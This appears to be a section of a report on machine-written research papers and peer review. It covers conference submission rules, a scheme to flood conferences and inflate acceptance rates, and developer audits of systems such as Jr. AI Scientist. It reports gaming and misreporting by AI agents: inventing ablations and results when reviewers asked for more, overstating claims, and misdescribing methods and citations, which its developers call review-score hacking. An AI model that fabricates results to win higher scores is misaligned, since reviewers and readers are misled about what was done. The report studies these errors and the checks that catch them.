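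Lu and colleagues ask whether reviewers should judge a paper on its merits before learning that it is machine-written, since they might mark it down if they knew. A conference could have authors disclose this to the organizers at submission, and to the reviewers only after they have scored the paper. The organizers would then know how many such papers they had, which they need to know to protect their reviewers' time.

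The three workshop papers gave reviewers little extra work, but a system can write papers far faster than people can review them. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make the strain on peer review much worse. Clune expects a lot of "slop and garbage" in the short term, although he predicts that AI systems will eventually do far better science than people. Aaron Schein, who helped organize the workshop that hosted the experiment, saw no way to take the technology back.

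Large numbers of bad papers could also distort which human papers are accepted. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that someone could flood a conference with machine-written papers to increase the number of submissions, the denominator of its acceptance rate. Conferences tend to keep this rate fairly steady; AAAI's has averaged 20.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

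A conference that receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 20% of them has 2,000 places. If someone adds 5,000 machine-written papers and the conference still accepts 20% of all submissions, it has 3,000 places. Even if the reviewers reject every machine-written paper, a genuine paper's chance of acceptance rises from 20% to 30%, and the conference unintentionally lowers its standard. Adding the papers would cost $75,000, at the warning's figure of $15 each, and would benefit whoever submitted them if some of the genuine papers were also theirs.

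The scheme works only if organizers keep the acceptance rate constant without asking why submissions rose by half. An organizer who noticed could set the number of places based on the genuine papers alone, but would have to tell them apart from the machine-written ones. Reviewers would still have spent their time on the 5,000 papers.

### Rules that conferences have adopted

ICLR's main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, Sui told Scientific American, and authors who use AI must state how they used it. Sui admitted that conferences and journals usually can't detect AI-generated contributions reliably. The rule would therefore be hard to enforce against someone who put their own name on a machine's work.

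A rule about references is easier to enforce, because someone can look up whether a cited work exists. ICLR (2026) reports in a retrospective on that year's reviewing that it desk-rejected every paper with confirmed hallucinated references and let authors appeal if the check was wrong. This partly explains why it desk-rejected more papers than usual.

The citation check penalizes carelessness by both human and machine authors. It may become less useful for identifying machine-written papers, because a developer can have a system verify its own citations before submission, and the audit of ScientistTwo already includes that step. This would still be an improvement, since the papers would then cite real work.

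Limiting submissions per author addresses the volume of machine-written papers more directly. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL, now allows each author at most 20 submissions, and at most 5 as first or joint first author. It also penalizes systematic spamming and account manipulation, and requires every author to have a profile with an accurate affiliation and career history. Adding 5,000 papers under these rules would take at least 1,000 different first authors, who would be much harder to find than $75,000 for computing.

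Such limits would not have affected any of the cases above, in which developers submitted between one and four papers. They also don't reduce the number of papers a system can write. Someone whose system produces hundreds of papers but who may submit only five as first author has to choose among them, and will probably use an automated reviewer if reading them all takes too long. Human reviewers would then see few of the bad papers, but those few would be the ones the automated reviewer had scored highest.

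## Errors that reviewers let through and the checks that found them

If people review only the machine-written papers that an automated reviewer rates highest, it matters which errors those papers contain. The most detailed evidence comes from developers who compared their own systems' papers with the code and results behind them. They found contaminated test data, invented experiments, overstated claims and bad citations, often in papers that human or automated reviewers had scored well.

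### The highest-scoring papers

Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, works like a new student assigned a paper to improve on. It receives one published paper with its source text and code, and looks for a limitation it can fix. Its coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, writes a new method and keeps changing it until it beats the published one, for up to 50 attempts. The system then runs ablations, writes a paper and revises it in three rounds. Some of the feedback for these revisions comes from The AI Scientist's automated reviewers, running on GPT-4o.

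The developers of Jr. AI Scientist started from three papers, with their authors' permission. LoCoOp and GL-MCM concern out-of-distribution detection, which is recognizing images that belong to none of a model's classes. Min-K%++ is a method for telling whether a given text was in a language model's training data. The system wrote six papers from each original, and a developer who knew that original well picked the best of the six after checking the text, results and code.

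*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* compares the three chosen papers with public papers from five other systems. One of these systems, AI-Researcher, starts from 15 to 20 existing papers. DeepReviewer, a language model trained on structured peer reviews, scored the papers. It was not used in the revisions, so it was a held-out reviewer for Jr. AI Scientist.

| System | Papers | Soundness (1–4) | Average rating (1–10) | Lowest and highest rating |
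|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 2.50–3.25 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 1.86 | 3.25 | 2.50–4.25 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 10 | 2.03 | 3.30 | 2.00–4.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 2.25 | 3.92 | 3.00–5.00 |
| Zochi | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.00–5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 2.75 | 5.75 | 5.00–6.25 |

Picking the best papers explains only a little of this lead, because all 18 papers from Jr. AI Scientist averaged 5.30. The original papers may explain some of it, since the system could build on their research problems, references and explanations. The three papers from The AI Scientist-v2 are probably its workshop submissions. If so, DeepReviewer gave at most 3.25 to a paper that human reviewers had scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

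In at least one case, choosing by score would have selected a worse paper. The developer picked a LoCoOp paper that DeepReviewer rated 6, although others in the same batch scored 6.25 and 6.50. The higher-scoring papers turned out to contain more false numbers and claims. A few papers can't establish a general rule, but this is what Goodhart's law would predict, because an invented result can make a paper look more thorough to a reviewer that sees only the text.

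### Wrong code and contaminated data

The workshop paper that human reviewers liked tested whether a penalty during training helps a neural network solve arithmetic expressions it has not seen before. Lu and colleagues examined the paper's code and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The program had drawn both sets at random from the same generator without removing duplicates.

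Lu and colleagues say that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results. This matters particularly for this paper because its main finding was that the penalty did not help, and the overlap could hide a real improvement. If the network remembered every repeated expression and got it right, a penalty that raised accuracy on new expressions from 50% to 60% would raise the reported accuracy only from 78.5% to 82.8%, less than half the real gain.

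Neither published review mentions the overlap between the training and test sets. A careful reader might have asked how the program kept them apart, but only the code shows that it didn't. Sakana AI says that the team reviewed the code for reproducibility and encouraged the system to repeat its experiments several times, but repeating them would only have produced more contaminated test sets.

Lu and colleagues also checked one of the paper's more impressive results, the high accuracy of a model that used attention, a mechanism for relating different parts of an input. They had to run a new experiment to do this, and found that the model's accuracy fell substantially on harder expressions, which suggests that the original task was easy.

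Jr. AI Scientist made a subtler mistake while trying to improve GL-MCM. Programs in this field usually test a method on batches that contain only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The system's code adjusted each image's score using statistics from its whole batch. Those statistics differ between the two kinds of batch, so they gave the method information about the right answer. Accuracy rose, but the gain would not carry over to a mixed stream of images.

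The system did not flag the error because its search ends when the new method beats the old one. The developers knew the convention and caught the error by inspection before publication. They say that it came up often in the GL-MCM experiments, and they expect such errors to persist even as coding agents improve. They also checked the three chosen papers and found no invalid methods of this kind.

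### Experiments and methods that the paper misreports

Reviewers often ask for more experiments, and a system can respond by inventing them. When an AI reviewer told Jr. AI Scientist that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. The developers list review-score hacking among the main risks they observed. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't reliably detect invented experiments, because the evidence is in the result files.

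Jr. AI Scientist's design makes this more likely because the system revises its text after the experiments have ended. The writing agent has no new results to add, so when a reviewer asks for more ablations, it can only decline the request or fabricate the results. AppliedScientist can run an experiment that a reviewer requests.

The developers told the agent not to invent data or results, and gave it fuller, better-organized summaries of the experiments it could report. The summaries were particularly important because the agent tended to keep inventing results when it had the instruction but too little real information. Even with both measures, the papers the developers chose as the best still contained some invented material.

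The LoCoOp paper, which DeepReviewer rated 6, contains several errors. It mentions testing an alternative way of scoring images, but the system never ran that test. It says that the method learned from 16 labelled images per class, when it used only one. It also doesn't mention that the experiments used a subset of the data.

The paper also misreports one of its ablations. The method puts more weight on modelling image backgrounds early in training and less later. The paper describes an ablation that replaced this schedule with constant weights, but the system reversed the schedule, putting more weight on backgrounds later. A reversed schedule could easily do worse than a constant one, so the result can't show how much the original schedule contributes.

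The developers found that fabrications tended to appear in ablations and secondary analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. Lu and colleagues report the same weakness in The AI Scientist, whose early versions made up whole ablation tables when they lacked the data. Explicit prompting reduced this, but the system still invented smaller details. For instance, its diffusion paper misstates the type of graphics processor used, although its main numbers match the experimental logs exactly.

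*BadScientist* (2025) found that papers written without any experiments have received acceptance-level scores from AI reviewers.

Papers can also misdescribe experiments that were run. The Min-K%++ paper, which received DeepReviewer's highest rating of the three (6.25), describes its method as "multi-scale" in the title, but the reported experiments did not use the program's optional multi-scale component. The developers say such mismatches arise because the coding agent makes so many changes while searching for an improvement that the program becomes too complicated to describe accurately.

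Human reviewers can be misled in the same way. The workshop paper's penalty acts on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol. Lu and colleagues warned that the paper's unclear description could make readers think the penalty acts on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, and so seems to have approved a different method from the one the system tested.

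### Claims that the results do not support

Some papers report the right numbers but misinterpret them. The AI Scientist's diffusion paper describes a change in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. Comparing the two numbers is enough to find the mistake. Lu and colleagues also doubt the paper's explanation for the improvements it did achieve. They suggest the model's two branches may work as a mixture of experts, a design in which separate parts of a network specialize, instead of separating overall shape from local detail as the paper claims.

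The Min-K%++ paper claims that its method beats the original method across the whole range of an important setting, but reports no results for the original across that range. It also describes "dramatic" changes in a graph where a developer could barely see a difference.

The LoCoOp paper presents explicit background modelling as a paradigm shift, but in its ablation table, preventing the new background component from learning lowered AUC by only 0.5 points from the full method's 93.0%. Removing a component adapted from the original LoCoOp lowered it by 5.8 points. This doesn't prove that the new component is unimportant, because freezing a component is milder than removing it. Still, a reader with only the paper could see that the table doesn't support so strong a claim.

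The prompts given to Jr. AI Scientist probably encouraged some of this. The agent that gives feedback on drafts is told to check the text against the results and report biased interpretations, but also to suggest more compelling wording "instead of flagging claims as overstated". The writing agent is told to leave out sections on limitations. These instructions would be easy to change, but the developers also describe misinterpretation as a general weakness of the system.

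AI reviewers did catch many faults of this kind when the developers submitted earlier versions of the three papers to Agents4Science. Eight of the nine reviews recommended rejection or borderline rejection. The reviewers objected to small improvements, missing comparisons with other methods and weak explanations of why the methods worked. The developers accepted these criticisms and said most also applied to the newer papers.

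One reviewer noticed that the system had used a simplified analysis for one language model and the full analysis for another, then attributed the difference in results to the models. Other reviewers objected that the GL-MCM paper tested as few as 100 images per dataset and reported no margins of error. The paper's AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.919. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, an AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.02, more than three times the improvement. Testing both methods on the same images and averaging over several datasets would reduce this uncertainty, but the paper should have reported by how much.

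The AI reviewers didn't always agree. One called the evaluation in the LoCoOp paper comprehensive and rigorous and strongly recommended acceptance. Another wanted more comparisons, margins of error and repeated runs. An average of the three scores would hide that only some reviewers had noticed the problem.

The developers concede that some of their system's improvements may be due to chance, since the search keeps changing the code until a variant beats the original.

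### When the numbers reproduce

A reviewer that can rerun the experiments might catch most of these errors. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested such a reviewer over five consecutive runs and reported all five. In each run, a research agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol picked its own question about society or the environment and answered it with public data. The agent had to save its plans before running the experiments and provide a single command that regenerated the reported numbers, tables and figures.

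The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, worked on a copy of each first draft and its records. It reran each study, checked whether the plans came before the results, looked for the evidence behind each claim and searched for earlier work. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four and minor revisions to the other, because the main faults were in the interpretation.

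The most serious fault was in a study of wetlands. The agent tested whether satellite embeddings, which summarize a year of images of a place as a list of numbers, help match wetlands that flood in similar patterns. As a control, it shuffled the embeddings so that they no longer matched their places. The shuffled embeddings changed the results about as much as the real ones did, so the apparent benefit was not evidence that the information in the embeddings helped.

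Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for when it would have to qualify its conclusion. The abstract of the first draft reported a benefit from the embeddings without the qualification this rule required. After the review, the agent rewrote the conclusion to say that it had not established any benefit.

Another abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Without the saved plan, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing. In a third study, the agent tested a correction on data that had little to correct, so its finding of no effect was largely predictable. A fourth took both its ground truth and the labels for checking that truth from the same database. Rerunning the studies any number of times would leave all of these faults in place.

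The reviewer made 40 criticisms, of which the research agent fully accepted 29 and partly accepted 11. This shows that the agent was willing to revise, but not that every criticism was right or every revision fixed the problem. The reviewer did not see the final versions.

The study's results on the accuracy of the numbers are encouraging, but five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The required command also made it hard for the agent to report invented numbers without failing the check, so the result may not apply to systems without such records. For the same reason, comparing the result with Jr. AI Scientist's fabrications from 2025 can't show how much newer models have improved.

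Fujimura acknowledges that rerunning an agent's own code is not an independent implementation and can't establish whether the labels are correct or the conclusions valid. Only AI models evaluated the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the report on the study, under Fujimura's direction. Two other AI models read the final papers without the code or records and judged most of them workshop-level or borderline. Giving these models the first drafts would have been more informative, because it would have shown which faults they could find from the text alone.

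### Bad citations and reused ideas

The workshop paper credits a 2016 work by Goodfellow and colleagues with inventing the LSTM, the type of network it tested, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber invented the LSTM in 1997. Sakana AI lists this among the system's "embarrassing" citation errors, and neither published review mentions it. A program that only checks whether cited works exist would also miss the error, because the 2016 work is real. In their summary of the reviews, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) nevertheless say that the reviewers found the paper technically sound overall.

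Jr. AI Scientist made similar mistakes. In margin notes on the LoCoOp paper, its developers marked seven cited works as unrelated to the points they were supposed to support. The Min-K%++ paper cites the wrong work for one of the language models it tests. It also never mentions Min-K%, the method that Min-K%++ builds on, and cites the paper that introduced Min-K% only as the source of its dataset. A program that checked whether that paper was in the bibliography would not detect this omission.

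This seems to happen because the system reads too little. When it adds a reference, it works from a summary of the abstract, so it can cite a paper for something the paper doesn't contain. Its citations are more reliable when it takes them from the original human-written paper, where it can see how that paper used them.

The developers had more success against invented references. During revisions, the agent sometimes changed authors' names in its bibliography or added nonexistent papers. The developers then required the agent to retrieve new references from Semantic Scholar and to use only a verified bibliography file. None of the three chosen papers cites a nonexistent work. The reference checks at Agents4Science and ICLR target this kind of error.

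A paper with a flawless bibliography can still repeat someone else's idea. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist can write a paper without discovering that its idea is old. They note that human researchers also reinvent ideas, but often learn of the earlier work when they present or discuss their own. An AI system has fewer such opportunities unless its developers build them in.

The Automated Reviewer is a weak safeguard against reused ideas because it doesn't search the literature. It can flag an old idea only if the underlying language model can recall it from training, so the novelty check before the experiments has to catch the others. According to Fujimura, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) independently tested the first AI Scientist and found that its literature review was weak and its experiments often failed.

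An AI system can produce an idea similar to a human team's without copying it. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist proposed an idea before a human team published a well-received and better-executed paper on a very similar one. A similarity score alone would not show who had the idea first or whether either side knew of the other's work, so someone has to compare the methods and the dates.

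### Which check catches which error

The cases above suggest what each kind of check can find. The table assumes that whoever rereads the paper knows the field, and that whoever compares it with the records has the code, the plans and all the results.

| Error | Rerunning the code | Looking up references | Expert reading the paper | Comparing the paper with code and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
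| Contaminated test data | No | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Invented experiments | Yes, if it covers every reported result | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Misdescribed methods | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Results left out | No | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Conclusions stronger than the results | No | No | Often | Often |
| Nonexistent references | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Real but unsuitable references | No | No | Often | No |
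| Reused ideas | No | No | Often, if the expert knows the earlier work | No |

Rerunning code and looking up references are the easiest checks to automate, but they miss most of these errors. A paper can pass both, with numbers that a program produced and references that exist, and still have tested the wrong thing or drawn the wrong conclusion. Filtering a large batch of papers this way should remove many fabrications, and the remaining errors will mostly take expertise to find.

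AI can also do part of the work of comparing a paper with its code and records. In the detection test by Luo and colleagues, a language model was much better at finding faults when it had logs and code, and Fujimura's reviewer found selective reporting by comparing a paper with its plan. Both checks needed records that many developers don't release. An AI auditor can also make the same mistakes as the research agent, particularly about conventions in a specialized field, so experts should still inspect a sample of the papers it passes.

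A stricter test than rerunning the code would be to have someone else write a new program from the paper's description alone. For the Min-K%++ paper, that program would have included the multi-scale component that the original experiments left out, and any difference in results would have exposed the mismatch without anyone reading the original code. For the workshop paper, a new program might have drawn separate training and test sets, or it might have repeated the mistake, because following the description would not have ruled out duplicates.
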